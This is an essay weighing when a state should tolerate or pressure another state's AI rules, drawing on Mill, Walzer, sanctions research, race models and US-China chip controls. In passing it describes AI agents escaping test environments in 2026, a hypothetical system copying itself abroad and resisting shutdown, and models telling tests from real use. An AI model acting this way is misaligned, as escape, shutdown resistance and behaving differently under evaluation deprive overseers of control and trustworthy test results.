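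Suppose a company in B publishes the weights of a model that can help amateurs break into hospital networks. If B knew that criminals were likely to use the model, A could reasonably accuse B of carelessness, because a careful government plans for foreseeable misuse. B could fairly answer a charge of attacking A by saying that the criminals do the harm, but that would be a poor answer to the charge of carelessness.

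B might also argue that similar weights are already available, so one more release makes little difference. This can be true, and A should measure the added danger rather than the total. But if every country used this excuse, nobody would have to take precautions, and the International Court of Justice rejected the same reasoning about greenhouse gases. A can therefore decline to tolerate the release of models that credible tests have shown to be hazardous. Objecting to all open-weight models would go too far, since most don't create a serious danger and many people abroad benefit from them. A also has to apply pressure before a release for it to do much good, because B cannot undo the release.

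In the third case, a developer in B loses control of a powerful AI system, which copies itself to computers abroad and resists attempts to shut it down. This is like the accidental explosion at the weapons store, because the system can cause harm without a criminal's involvement. Banning the developer's products would not protect A, since the system might escape before the developer had sold anything. Such a catastrophe could also be irreversible. Self-government gives B the least protection from interference in this case.

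The chance of such a catastrophe is disputed. The Commission judges risk by what a properly informed observer knew or should have known. Such an observer would consider the incidents of 2026, in which agents escaped test environments. Those incidents are evidence that containment can fail, but they did limited damage, so they are not evidence that a catastrophe is likely. The observer would also not treat a clean test result as proof of safety, because Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. The most capable agents in 2026 were American, so other countries have at least as much reason on these grounds to question American rules as Chinese ones.

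### When the complaining state imposes the larger risk

A state with careful developers can still endanger the world more than a state with careless ones, if it has many more powerful systems. All the numbers in the following example are invented. A and B both have systems that might cause a disaster killing people in both countries:

| | State A (stricter) | State B (weaker) |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful systems | 12 | 2 |
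| Yearly chance of disaster from each | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| Yearly chance from all of them | about 0.6% | about 0.4% |

If the dangers are independent, the chance of a year without a disaster is 0.9995¹² × 0.998², or about 99.0%. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore about 1.0% in a year and about 9.5% over ten years.

If B adopted A's rules and its systems became as safe as A's, the yearly chance would fall to about 0.7%, and the ten-year chance to about 6.8%. B's weaker regime therefore adds about 0.3 percentage points a year, half of what A's own developers add. A could get the same reduction without B's help by halving the risk from its own systems.

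A is right that each of B's systems is four times as dangerous as one of A's, and better rules in B would save lives in both countries. But B can reasonably ask why it should make sacrifices to remove 0.3 percentage points of risk while A keeps 0.6. If A relies on the principle that no state may expose foreigners to more than a 0.3% yearly chance of disaster, A itself violates that principle. A might answer that its systems do more good, for example by speeding up medical research, but it would then have to let B defend its risks in the same way.

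This weakens A's standing, meaning its authority to blame B or demand that B change, but it doesn't excuse B. Brunnée notes that the European Court of Human Rights, in a climate case against Switzerland, refused to let a state escape responsibility by pointing to that of others. A can still warn B about a flaw and protect its own hospitals. A's weaker standing matters most if A wants to punish B. A could improve its standing by making its own systems safer and letting foreign experts check them. Countries with no powerful systems of their own could make the same complaint against both A and B without this difficulty.

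If each of B's systems instead had a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster, B's weaker regime would add about 0.9 points a year and A would be the smaller source of danger. Nobody knows the real figures. Still, the United States may well be in A's position, since its leading developers have better safeguards against misuse than their Chinese rivals but also run the most capable agents. American officials would need to estimate the risk from both countries before treating Chinese rules as the main threat.

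### Whether the limit leaves anything to tolerate

Almost every policy affects foreigners. When a large country raises interest rates, people abroad can lose their jobs, and when B relaxes its AI rules, A's developers may lose customers and demand looser rules. If any effect on foreigners were enough to rule out tolerating a policy, there would be almost no policies left for states to tolerate.

The International Law Commission left harm from monetary and socio-economic policies out of its rules on preventing cross-border harm, and it described effects between states as "tolerable" as long as they are not "significant". It defines significant harm as more than detectable but not necessarily serious. That is a low threshold for requiring a state to take precautions, and a state should have to meet a higher one before it threatens another.

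For AI, it makes more sense to ask what people could lose than whether the harm has a physical cause. States have no right to inflict death, injury or the loss of hospitals or electricity on one another. Losing customers to a foreign competitor is usually not this kind of harm, because nobody has a right to keep their customers. Under this test, A would still tolerate many of B's policies, including its rules on hiring tools, copyright and political speech, as long as their effects stay mostly in B.

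The Commission considers probability as well as seriousness. It counts a high chance of significant harm and a low chance of disaster, but not a very low chance of merely significant harm. Extinction is hard to fit into this scheme. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing eight billion people equals 8,000 expected deaths a year, so on that calculation even a far-fetched danger could justify interference. Druzin and colleagues come close to this problem when they start from general agreement that the risk is not zero, since that is also true of many imaginable dangers, including some that strict regulation might cause by delaying medicines.

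A better threshold is "plausible indications" of a risk, the standard used in the climate opinion. For AI, these could include repeated tests showing that a model helps with attacks, or a developer's own reports that its agents escape containment. Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people exposed. When the evidence is weaker, A can make less demanding requests of B, such as for test results or a short delay.

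While B can still order a developer to switch a model off, A may have time to see whether B's rules work. An open release can't be reversed this way, so A has reason to object earlier and with less evidence when B is about to allow one. A could ask for a staged release, which would burden B much less than a ban.

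## Arguments for restraint

A state can have a sound objection to another country's AI rules and still have good reason not to force a change. In *Tolerance and theocracy*, Michael Blake compares two explanations of why a liberal state should sometimes tolerate a non-liberal one. He rejects the strong view, which he associates with Rawls, that the other government's outlook deserves respect in itself, as a fellow citizen's mistaken religion does. He prefers the weak view, that liberal values apply everywhere but are too abstract to settle which institutions a country should have. On this view, working that out is important, and a society that tries can deserve respect even when it makes mistakes.

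On the strong view, state A might respect state B's willingness to take more risk with AI as a reasonable alternative to its own caution. On the weak view, A can insist that people in B deserve protection from dangerous models but should admit that this doesn't settle whether B needs outside testing, licensing or strict liability.

Blake thinks the fear of instability or wasted effort is a moral reason for restraint, since sanctions that achieve nothing still hurt people, but he doesn't count restraint for that reason as tolerance. In his sense, a tolerant state holds back even when interference would work. On Forst's broader definition, any reason that outweighs the objection can support toleration. Blake's distinction is still useful, because if A could change B's rules easily and safely, only the principled reasons for restraint would remain.

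### Learning from different rules

The case for restraint from human fallibility goes:

1. Nobody yet knows which AI rules protect people best.
2. Countries with different rules let everyone compare the results.
3. If A made B copy its rules, it would end the comparison.
4. So A should not force its rules on B while the evidence is thin.

Mill argued in *On Liberty* that people who silence an opinion assume their own infallibility. A government that imposes an untried rule on everyone makes a similar assumption and loses the chance to find out that it was wrong.

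Some useful comparisons are already possible. For example, New York will soon require much faster incident reports than California does, and regulators could check whether the faster reports help anyone respond or mostly contain guesses.

One weakness of such comparisons is that the same developers operate in several places. A company that must report to New York within three days will probably tell California at the same time, so the two states' results may look identical. A can learn from B only if B publishes what happens, so the argument gives A a reason to press B, at least verbally, for test results and incident reports.

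A more serious problem is that nobody can learn from an experiment whose failure is a global disaster. Suppose four countries must choose between two testing rules. One rule works perfectly, the other leaves a 10% chance of disaster over ten years in each country that uses it, and nobody can tell which is which. If two countries adopt each rule and disasters stay local, then after a disaster in one country, the other country using the faulty rule knows to switch. If any disaster would be global, the chance of one is 1 − 0.9², or 19%, and the warning comes too late for everybody. If all four countries had instead used one rule, picked at random, the chance would have been half of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 17%. So in this invented case, variety in rules makes a global disaster slightly more likely and loses most of its value.

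However, the objection doesn't show that everyone should adopt A's rule, since A may have picked the faulty one. It better supports a common minimum. For example, every country could require tests for hacking ability but decide for itself who runs them.

Countries can also learn from failures that stop short of disaster. The AI agents that escaped from test environments in 2026, for example, did limited damage but showed developers where containment was weak. The fallibility argument applies well to dangers like fraud and most hacking, which produce many small failures before any large one, but it is weak for a danger that might be global the first time it appears.

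### Self-government

Another argument for restraint would apply even if A knew that its rules were better:

1. Institutions tend to last only when the people who live under them want them.
2. Foreigners seldom know a society well enough to judge what its people want.
3. So foreigners should let each people settle its own institutions.

The first premise comes from Mill's 1859 essay *A Few Words on Non-Intervention*. Mill asked whether a free country may help another people fight their own rulers for free institutions, and answered, "as a general rule, No." He thought the only real test of whether a people were ready for freedom was whether they would struggle for it. He argued that liberty that foreigners won for them would have "nothing real, nothing permanent", because people who had not fought for it would soon lose it to some general or faction.

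Mill allowed several exceptions to the rule of non-intervention. A state could act in self-defence, and it could help a people held down by a foreign power or by rulers who relied on foreign troops. He also denied that "barbarians" had any rights as nations. Modern defenders of the rule have to drop that last exception, which let powerful states decide who deserved its protection.

Mill's reasoning applies only in part to AI. If one state's regulator requires tests because another state has threatened penalties, the regulator has little motive to read the results carefully and may abandon the tests when the threat ends. But a testing rule needs much less public devotion than a free constitution does, because engineers can run a good test under a rule they would not have chosen.

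The second premise comes from Walzer's *The Moral Standing of States* (1980), which argues that foreigners should presume a "fit" between a people and its government, meaning that the people govern themselves, or let themselves be governed, according to their own traditions. Foreigners lack direct experience of the loyalties, compromises and resentments that hold the society together. Walzer allows them to call a government illegitimate but not to make war on it, because the decision to rebel belongs to its citizens.

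Walzer illustrates this with an imaginary Algeria, where a revolution has produced a repressive religious dictatorship with deep roots in the country's culture. Sweden has a chemical that would painlessly turn all Algerians into Swedish-style social democrats if added to the water supply. He is certain that Sweden should not use it, even though he assumes his readers would much prefer the Swedish system. The Algerians' religion and politics have value for them, and the chemical would replace a political process that belongs to them.

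The presumption has exceptions, but none of them covers weak AI rules. Foreigners can disregard it when a government massacres, enslaves or expels very large numbers of its people, or when a nation within the state is in active revolt. They may also intervene in a civil war to offset another power's intervention.

One objection is that the people of B may have had no part in making its AI rules. Walzer replies that no people has ever freely chosen its institutions from the full range of possibilities, and that institutions everywhere result from long struggles. This reply is reasonable for a religion or a constitution with centuries of history, but it works less well for a filing rule that officials drafted in 2023, because nobody has had time to grow attached to it. The presumption protects such a rule only indirectly, by protecting the government's authority to make rules.

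Democracies also make some AI rules without public involvement. No legislature voted on the letter that led Anthropic to switch off its models in June. Americans can vote out the officials responsible, which gives them more control over later rules than people in authoritarian countries have. But a government that ignores every foreign rule made without public involvement would have to ignore some American rules too.

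Philosophers disagree about how many states the argument protects. *Against Democratic Interventionism* (2015) discusses a later book in which Blake offers principled toleration only to liberal democracies. The United States and Sweden, for example, may disagree about fair market regulations, but neither may coerce the other into adopting its interpretation of liberalism. Disputes between Europe and the United States over AI testing look similar. The essay would extend this protection to some nondemocratic societies, if all their citizens, including minorities, willingly take part in a shared political project and reasonably value it. Walzer's presumption would protect nearly every state from invasion. It clearly favors China's AI rules, while Blake's view does not protect them. The essay's view protects them only if China's dissenters and minorities really are willing participants.

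Walzer rules out war and any foreign attempt to settle another country's constitution, but he says in a note that he does not mean to exclude every use of diplomatic and economic pressure. A trade penalty aimed at one testing rule might therefore be permissible. Holder (2015), reviewing *Justice and Foreign Policy*, explains that Blake would also require a liberal state to be able to justify the coercion from the standpoint of the people who suffer it. A could more easily justify a measure that would also protect B's hospitals than one that would only make B's people poorer.

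Finally, the argument depends on a society's politics mostly affecting its own members. The philosopher Charles Beitz objected that interdependence had made this false. Walzer answered that states were never perfectly self-enclosed, and that former colonies would hardly value independence so much if it meant nothing. His reply is a good defence of self-government in general, but it gives A no reason to accept B's choice to endanger A's patients.

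### Whether economic pressure works

Practical critics of pressure can leave B's rights aside and argue that threats would probably fail:

1. Economic pressure harms people, many of whom had no say in the policy at issue.
2. A should cause that harm only if it has a reasonable chance of changing the policy.
3. Economic pressure usually fails to change what governments do.
4. So A should usually refrain from it.

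The best-known evidence for the third premise comes from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, in which Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) studied 174 cases, most of them from between 1914 and 2000. Some cases had more than one phase or goal, so the researchers judged 204 outcomes. They scored each outcome on two 1-to-4 scales, one for how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They then multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success. By this measure, 70 outcomes (34%) were successes. The threshold is low, since a score of 9 means that sanctions made a modest contribution to a goal the country only partly achieved.

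Success depended heavily on the goal and the target:

| Type of case | Success, all goals | Success, modest policy changes |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 34% | 51% |
| Friendly relations beforehand | 46% | 50% |
| Neutral relations | 33% | 68% |
| Hostile relations | 19% | 13% |
| Democratic target | 47% | 69% |
| Autocratic target | 28% | 39% |

Some of these percentages rest on few cases. Successful sanctions also cost the target more, averaging 3.3% of national output compared with 1.6% for failures, excluding the extreme case of Iraq. They were shorter too, lasting 4.4 years on average, compared with 8.4 for failures.

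Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined an earlier edition of the study, which claimed 40 successes in 115 cases, and accepted only five of them. He found that direct or indirect military force had settled 18 of the other disputes. In eight cases he found no evidence that the target had made the concession, six were not economic sanctions, and three were unclear. He argues that sanctions usually fail because nationalism makes people willing to endure a lot of hardship, and because governments find substitute goods or shift the burden onto their opponents.

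Kimberly Ann Elliott, who co-wrote the original study, replied, and Pape maintained his position in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. Much of their disagreement is about what should count as success. Pape asked whether sanctions work without force, whereas Hufbauer and colleagues often credit sanctions that worked alongside it. Their 2007 results give Pape some support, since seven of the nine successes against hostile targets involved force or the threat of it. Pape's question is more relevant to a government that wants better AI testing and does not intend to use force to get it.

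Newer data are not much more encouraging. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Sanctions*, review a database of 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. Among goals unrelated to security, attempts to change a specific policy failed most often. This seems to conflict with the 51% success rate for modest changes, but a "specific policy" can be a major one, and the database relies on official statements about whether sanctions succeeded. An update of Hufbauer's figures in Cato Unbound, an online magazine, records 16 successes and 19 failures for modest goals between 1970 and 2014. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, summarises the academic consensus as a success rate of about 40% for conventional sanctions and about 20% for most targeted ones, including those on a single sector. CNAS (2019) advises on how to improve those rates.

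Such figures probably understate the value of pressure, because a count of imposed sanctions misses the cases where a state gave way to the threat alone. Felbermayr and colleagues suspect that large countries often got their way with smaller ones like this before the 1970s. Pressure can also be worth applying when its success rate is low. If the alternative is a serious chance of mass death, a one-in-five chance of preventing it could justify a costly measure.

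Pressure over technology rules is in some ways more likely to succeed than typical sanctions, and in other ways less. A request for one more test before release is modest and would put little burden on B, which favours success. But B can pass the rule and not enforce it, and if B's leaders think AI will decide future wars, they won't regard a limit on training as modest. Relative size also matters. The median sanctioning country in the Hufbauer data had an economy nearly 105 times as large as its target's, while the American economy is less than twice as large as China's. Hufbauer and colleagues also warn against expecting much from sanctions on large, stable, hostile autocracies. On these findings, pressure between friendly democracies seems more likely to work than American pressure on China.

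### What chip controls changed

American chip controls are a doubtful example of sanctions. Pape distinguishes sanctions, which try to change a government's behaviour by making it poorer, from a strategic embargo, which withholds critical goods to hold back an adversary's military strength. An embargo can succeed without changing the adversary's policy, so whether the chip controls have limited what Chinese developers can build is a separate question from whether they have changed Chinese safety policy.

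The evidence suggests that the controls have delayed the growth of Chinese developers' capacity but not stopped it. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay that strongly opposes the controls, notes that DeepSeek released its V3 and R1 models more than two years after the first broad controls of October 2022. It also quotes Jack Clark of Anthropic as saying that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited computing power. Clark works for a rival, but his remark is consistent with tests in 2026 in which Kimi K3 was less capable at hacking than the best American models.

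Chinese safety policy also changed while the controls were in force. China introduced its rules for generative AI in 2023, presented a new AI safety institute at the Paris summit in February 2025, and published broader risk frameworks in 2025 and 2026. But this timing is weak evidence that the controls caused the changes. Rules on labelling and political content have obvious domestic purposes, and because the controls aimed to slow Chinese AI, Chinese officials had little reason to expect chips in return for better safety testing.

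Some people at the Shanghai conference blamed the chip shortage for limited testing. If they were right, the effect on safety practice may even have been harmful. Their explanation is plausible, but labs that want more chips have a motive to give it. Comparing how much testing each lab did before and after it lost access to chips would provide better evidence.

The Cairo Review goes further and argues that American policy has blocked progress on an international safety regime. That seems too strong, because the essay itself describes Chinese experts presenting their institute in Paris, and China has since taken part in the International AI Safety Report. The controls may well have made cooperation harder without ending it.

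### Safety demands that look like containment

Pressure could also leave A in more danger than before. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, described how countries that want only to be safe can end up threatening one another. In the case of AI, the argument goes:

1. B can't observe A's motives directly.
2. A measure that A takes for its own safety may leave B weaker.
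3. If B suspects that this was the purpose, it will build faster and reveal less.
4. A would then be less safe, so it should avoid demands that B could reasonably take as a threat.

*The Security Dilemma Revisited* explains that this is the basis of Jervis's "spiral model", in which each side's precautions make the other more afraid even though neither wants to dominate.

A simple game shows how a small loss of trust can start a race. Suppose B's government values the outcome at 4 if both countries develop AI carefully, 3 if only B races, 2 if both race, and 0 if only A races. If B thinks the chance that A will be careful is *p*, care is worth 4*p* to B, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. B will choose care only if *p* is above two-thirds. If a hostile demand from A lowers *p* from 0.7 to 0.6, B will start to race, although its goals haven't changed.

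Jervis argues that cooperation becomes more likely when being exploited does less damage. In this game, if being careful alone were worth 1 to B instead of 0, B would choose care whenever *p* was above one-half, and the same demand from A would do no harm. A could help raise this payoff by sharing safety techniques that don't slow development, or by agreeing to inspections that would reveal early on if either side began to race.

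Jervis also thinks the dilemma is milder when defence has the advantage over attack and when each side can tell a defensive measure from an offensive one. Some AI safety measures are easy to recognise as defensive. If A repairs the software in its own hospitals, it threatens nobody. A request that B test models for help with biological weapons also looks fairly innocent, especially if A's developers run the same tests. Measures related to hacking are harder to classify, because a model that finds software flaws can help people repair or exploit them. If A asks to examine B's model, B may suspect that A wants to learn what B can attack. A demand that only B stop large training runs would look like an attempt to keep B behind, whatever A's reasons.

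A's record also affects how B interprets its demands. In the book discussed in *Against Democratic Interventionism*, Blake warns that states are prone to intervene for selfish reasons, and that illiberal states may copy the practice. If A uses safety as an excuse to protect its companies from competition, B will find A's later, more sincere warnings harder to believe. In *Understanding and improving sanctions today*, Sabatini and Isard (2025) advise governments imposing sanctions to announce a limited goal at the start. In an AI dispute, B would then know which test it had to run and what A would do in return.

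The opposite danger is that B's leaders may read restraint as weakness. If they want an advantage more than safety, they may take A's silence as permission to go ahead. Mill thought Britain had made this mistake in 1849, when Russia helped Austria crush the Hungarian revolution. He believed a joint warning from Britain and France would have kept Russia out or led to its defeat. Instead, the two countries fought Russia five years later, in harder circumstances and without Hungary as an ally. Nobody can know whether the warning would have worked, but the example shows why restraint is not automatically safer.

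Which danger is greater depends on what B wants, and A may not know. A can find out more by making a small offer that would be easy to withdraw, such as letting foreign experts examine one of its tests. If B mainly fears A, it has reason to return the gesture. If B takes what A offers and repeatedly refuses to do anything comparable, A has better grounds for firmness. Some measures, such as protecting its own networks, make sense for A whatever B wants.

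### When danger is grave and near

The reasons for restraint differ in what they rule out and in how well they hold up in an emergency:

| Reason | Does it support silence? | Does it support non-coercion? | If grave danger to outsiders is near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallibility | No | Yes, while evidence is thin | Mostly lapses |
| Self-government | No | Yes, most clearly against force | Gives way to self-defence |
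| Ineffectiveness | Only if criticism would backfire | Yes, if pressure would probably fail | Remains |
| Security dilemma | Sometimes, in public | Yes, if B is mainly afraid | Remains, and may grow stronger |

The principled reasons for restraint permit open criticism. Countries can't learn from one another's rules unless someone points out the failures, and Mill allowed a free country to give foreign reformers "the moral support of its opinion". But there are sometimes practical reasons to stay silent in public. A public accusation can make B's citizens rally behind their government, or convince its officials that A is preparing something worse, so a private warning to B's regulator may do more good.

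The principled reasons for restraint are the first to be outweighed in an emergency. If a developer in state B is about to release a model that credible tests show could disable hospitals across the world, state A can't wait for a comparison of national rules, and B's right to govern itself doesn't include a right to let that happen. Mill wrote that his exception for self-defence rested on considerations "paramount to" the reasons against intervention and did not refute them. A should therefore ask B to stop the release, but should not interfere with the rest of B's regime.

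The practical reasons for restraint still apply when the danger is serious. Sanctions that take four years to work can't stop a release due next month. Threats are also most dangerous when both sides expect a decisive change soon. The Cairo Review warns that uncertainty about who is ahead could lead either country to consider attacking the other's data centres. If A has only weeks, it will usually do better to send B the test results, request a short delay and start repairing the systems that the model could attack.

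## Arguments for pressure

A government that leaves a careless rival alone may hurt its own developers, because those who take precautions can lose ground to those who don't. It therefore has a reason to press for change even if no danger crosses its border. It might also act for the sake of the people who live under the weaker rules, or to avoid helping their government do wrong. Some Americans also argue that the United States should extend its lead in AI before talks with China, because the lead would give it more leverage.

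### Racing against a careless rival

The competitive argument goes:

1. Precautions cost developers time and money.
2. Finishing ahead of competitors brings a large reward.
3. So if state B lets its developers skip precautions, developers in state A must skip them too or risk losing.
4. A therefore has a reason to get B's rules raised.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the third step mathematically. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where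 *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows its own capability or any other team's. If *n* teams choose the same safety level *s*, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to the team, so its expected gain is ε*se*/µ. But it also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = µ/(*en*), and the chance of disaster is then 1 − µ/(*en*). If µ is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety.

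When µ and enmity (*e*) both equal 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If enmity falls to 0.5, the risk falls to zero with two teams and to 60% with five. If the two teams with maximum enmity can see each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because the stronger team cuts safety whenever the weaker one is close behind.

These teams choose only once, so none can respond to what a rival does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Only racing is stable when the risk of disaster is low, only restraint is stable when it is high, and either can last in between. In this model, secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that hides its progress can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. The two results about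 information are compatible, because seeing a close rival tempts a team that must choose once to race, but helps a firm that can still respond to deter cheating. A demand for transparency is therefore more useful if both sides can act on what they learn.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much a common rule could achieve. In an illustrative model, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a rule chosen for their joint benefit, they take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 4.1%. The 75% is an assumption borrowed from a scenario, so the difference between the two cases matters more than the exact percentages. One company slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down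 only partially. The model supports a rule that binds everyone, but it can't show that threatening a state with a weaker regime is a good way to get one.

### What threats and assurances change

Whether pressure helps depends on the kind of race. Each cell in the tables below gives the outcome's value to A, then its value to B. The numbers are invented.

In the first race, each government cares more about winning than about safety:

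| | B is careful | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A cuts safety | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A is careful, B gets 3 from being careful and 4 from cutting safety. If A cuts safety, B gets 0 from being careful and 1 from cutting safety. B therefore does better by cutting safety whatever A does. The same is true for A, so both cut safety and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by being careful. Assurance doesn't help here, because B would cut safety even if it were certain that A would be careful.

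A penalty can change the result. If B loses 2 points for cutting safety, B does better by being careful, whatever A does. But if only B faces the penalty, A will still cut safety, and A will get 4 and B will get 0. B therefore has good reason to resist a penalty that applies only to B. If the same penalty applies to both, both are careful and each gets 3.

In the second race, both governments fear a disaster more than they fear losing. The values are the same as in the earlier example of how mistrust can start a race:

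| | B is careful | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A cuts safety | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now B prefers to be careful if A is careful and to cut safety if A cuts it. Assurance works because it can raise B's estimate of the probability that A will be careful above the two-thirds that B needs. A 1-point penalty on cutting safety would lower that threshold to one-third. However, threatening the penalty may also make B trust A less. Suppose B's estimate starts at 0.5, which is too low for B to be careful without a penalty. If the threat lowers the estimate to 0.4, B becomes careful. If it lowers the estimate to 0.3, B cuts safety and incurs the penalty.

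Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find both situations in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which models two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking. When the states are almost level and neither thinks a catastrophe much worse than losing, both race. When they fear catastrophe more, each would pause if it could count on the other to pause too. A may therefore be able to move B from the first table to the second by convincing B's officials of the danger. Sharing alarming test results with them is about the mildest form of pressure, and in this model it could do more good than a penalty.

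### Whether weak rules spread

The competitive argument also depends on the assumption that weak rules in one country lead others to weaken theirs. The best example is tax policy, where many governments have cut corporate rates since the 1980s, partly to attract profits that companies can easily move. In 2021 more than 130 countries and territories agreed on a 15% minimum rate for large multinationals, which reduces the gain from undercutting other countries.

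Environmental rules have had less effect of this kind. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025) cites a review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, who concluded that such rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology. Factories are harder to move than profits, and the cost of meeting pollution rules is often a minor factor when a company chooses a site.

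Strict rules can spread too. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect", after the state's car emission standards. Carmakers wanted to sell in California, and once they could meet its standards they had less reason to oppose similar ones elsewhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor, described a "Brussels effect", in which companies follow EU rules worldwide because the European market is too big to give up and making separate versions of a product costs too much.

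AI partly fits Bradford's account. Because training a frontier model is so expensive, a developer would rather sell one model everywhere, and a test that Europe requires before release can then protect people elsewhere. But a developer can vary the filters on an online service by country, or keep a product out of Europe. A Chinese company that gives away its weights and earns little in Europe has less to lose by ignoring European rules.

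Weak rules abroad have given opponents of regulation an argument. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, David Sacks, Donald Trump's AI adviser, wrote that Trump had been right to rescind the Biden administration's AI order because the order had held back American companies without regard to whether China would restrict its own. Abiri sees a similar pressure in China, where the final 2023 rules on generative AI dropped the draft's blanket licensing requirement, though Abiri admits that outsiders have to guess at Beijing's motives. Yet California, New York and Illinois passed frontier AI laws while politicians in Washington were warning about China. Weak foreign rules seem to make strict rules harder to pass, but not impossible, so A should check that its developers are losing ground before it blames B's rules.

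### Speaking for people under the weaker rules

B's people are often the first to use its models and to be harmed by them. If their safety matters as much as anyone else's, A shouldn't ignore them just because they live in another country, especially when they can't vote their government out.

The obvious objection is that people in B may not have asked A to speak for them. They may know the risk and accept it for the sake of cheaper medical advice, and a trade penalty could make them poorer without making them safer. A has a good answer if they have asked for help. In 1959 Albert Luthuli, the president of the African National Congress, called for a foreign boycott of South Africa, knowing that black South Africans would suffer from it, so foreigners who joined could say they were answering a request. But opponents of apartheid disagreed about such pressure. Helen Suzman, for years the only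 member of her anti-apartheid party in parliament, argued against sanctions because of the harm to the poor.

Requests about AI have been less direct. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64% of Americans said that superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. A European official could quote that figure when urging Congress to act, but it doesn't show that Americans want Europe to put tariffs on them until Congress acts. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter, discussed by the Washington think tank IFP, asking the US government to support an international effort to prepare ways of slowing automated AI research. A European official could quote the letter too, but the employees were appealing to their own government, not asking other countries to put pressure on it.

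Where people can't speak freely, their silence is poor evidence that they accept their country's AI rules. Outsiders can still look for proposals that local experts have made in public. Chinese specialists, for example, have proposed emergency powers to halt a model. Exiles can speak more freely, but they may want things that people at home don't.

How much permission A needs depends on what it plans to do. It can publish tests of B's models in B's languages without anyone's permission, since people in B can ignore the results. Before imposing a penalty that would hurt those people, A should have evidence that many of them want it, unless the danger is so grave that waiting for such evidence would be reckless.

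### Selling into a weakly governed market

If A's companies sell chips to a developer in B whose work A considers dangerously careless, A may be complicit in that work rather than merely tolerating it. On this argument, A shouldn't knowingly contribute to a serious wrong, and it can stop contributing without claiming any right to run B's affairs.

American hardware contributes to Chinese models. Anthropic cites press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their leading models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. According to IFP, the US government has approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip to China, and the White House has asserted that Moonshot trained Kimi K3, which once completed a simulated network attack, on even newer Nvidia chips rented in Thailand.

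Advanced chips are harder to buy elsewhere than most goods, which weakens the argument sellers often make that a buyer they refuse will go to someone else. IFP estimates that the United States and its allies have an advantage of 50 to 100 times over China in producing AI computing power, so a Chinese developer can't easily replace the chips it is refused.

A better reply is that chips are general-purpose. The same data centre can train a medical model or a hacking model, and a seller is less responsible for the hacking model if it had no reason to expect it. If chip shortages do limit testing in Chinese labs, refusing to sell may also leave people no safer. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) suggests that restrictions may have raised the value of models that users can run and adapt themselves, which are the hardest to control.

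It also matters which wrong A wants to avoid contributing to. Much of Anthropic's complaint concerns surveillance in Xinjiang and the Chinese military's use of AI. A seller who withholds chips for those reasons should keep refusing even if Chinese developers adopted the world's best safety tests. A seller worried only about careless testing could instead make the sale conditional on tests, using its chips as leverage.

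Complicity can justify A in stopping its own sales, but it gives A much less reason to stop everyone else's. IFP supports a bill that would require the US government to negotiate with allies over chipmaking equipment or impose controls unilaterally. It argues that the United States should stay ahead of China, an aim that goes well beyond avoiding complicity. It also notes that while chips are scarce, each one sold to China is one fewer for American organisations, however carefully Chinese developers behave.

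### Getting ahead before negotiating

In its May 2026 paper on competition with China, Anthropic argues that talks on AI safety will go "best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Whoever builds the most capable AI will have the most influence over its rules, and democracies should have that influence.
2. In a neck-and-neck race, companies rush their releases and governments hesitate to regulate.
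3. By tightening chip controls and stopping Chinese developers from training on the outputs of American models, the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.
4. Such a lead would give Washington leverage over Beijing.
5. So the United States should build the lead in order to get better results from safety talks.

The race models support the second premise. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when teams can see one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At maximum enmity, the safety level equals the lead, so a team that leads by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2.

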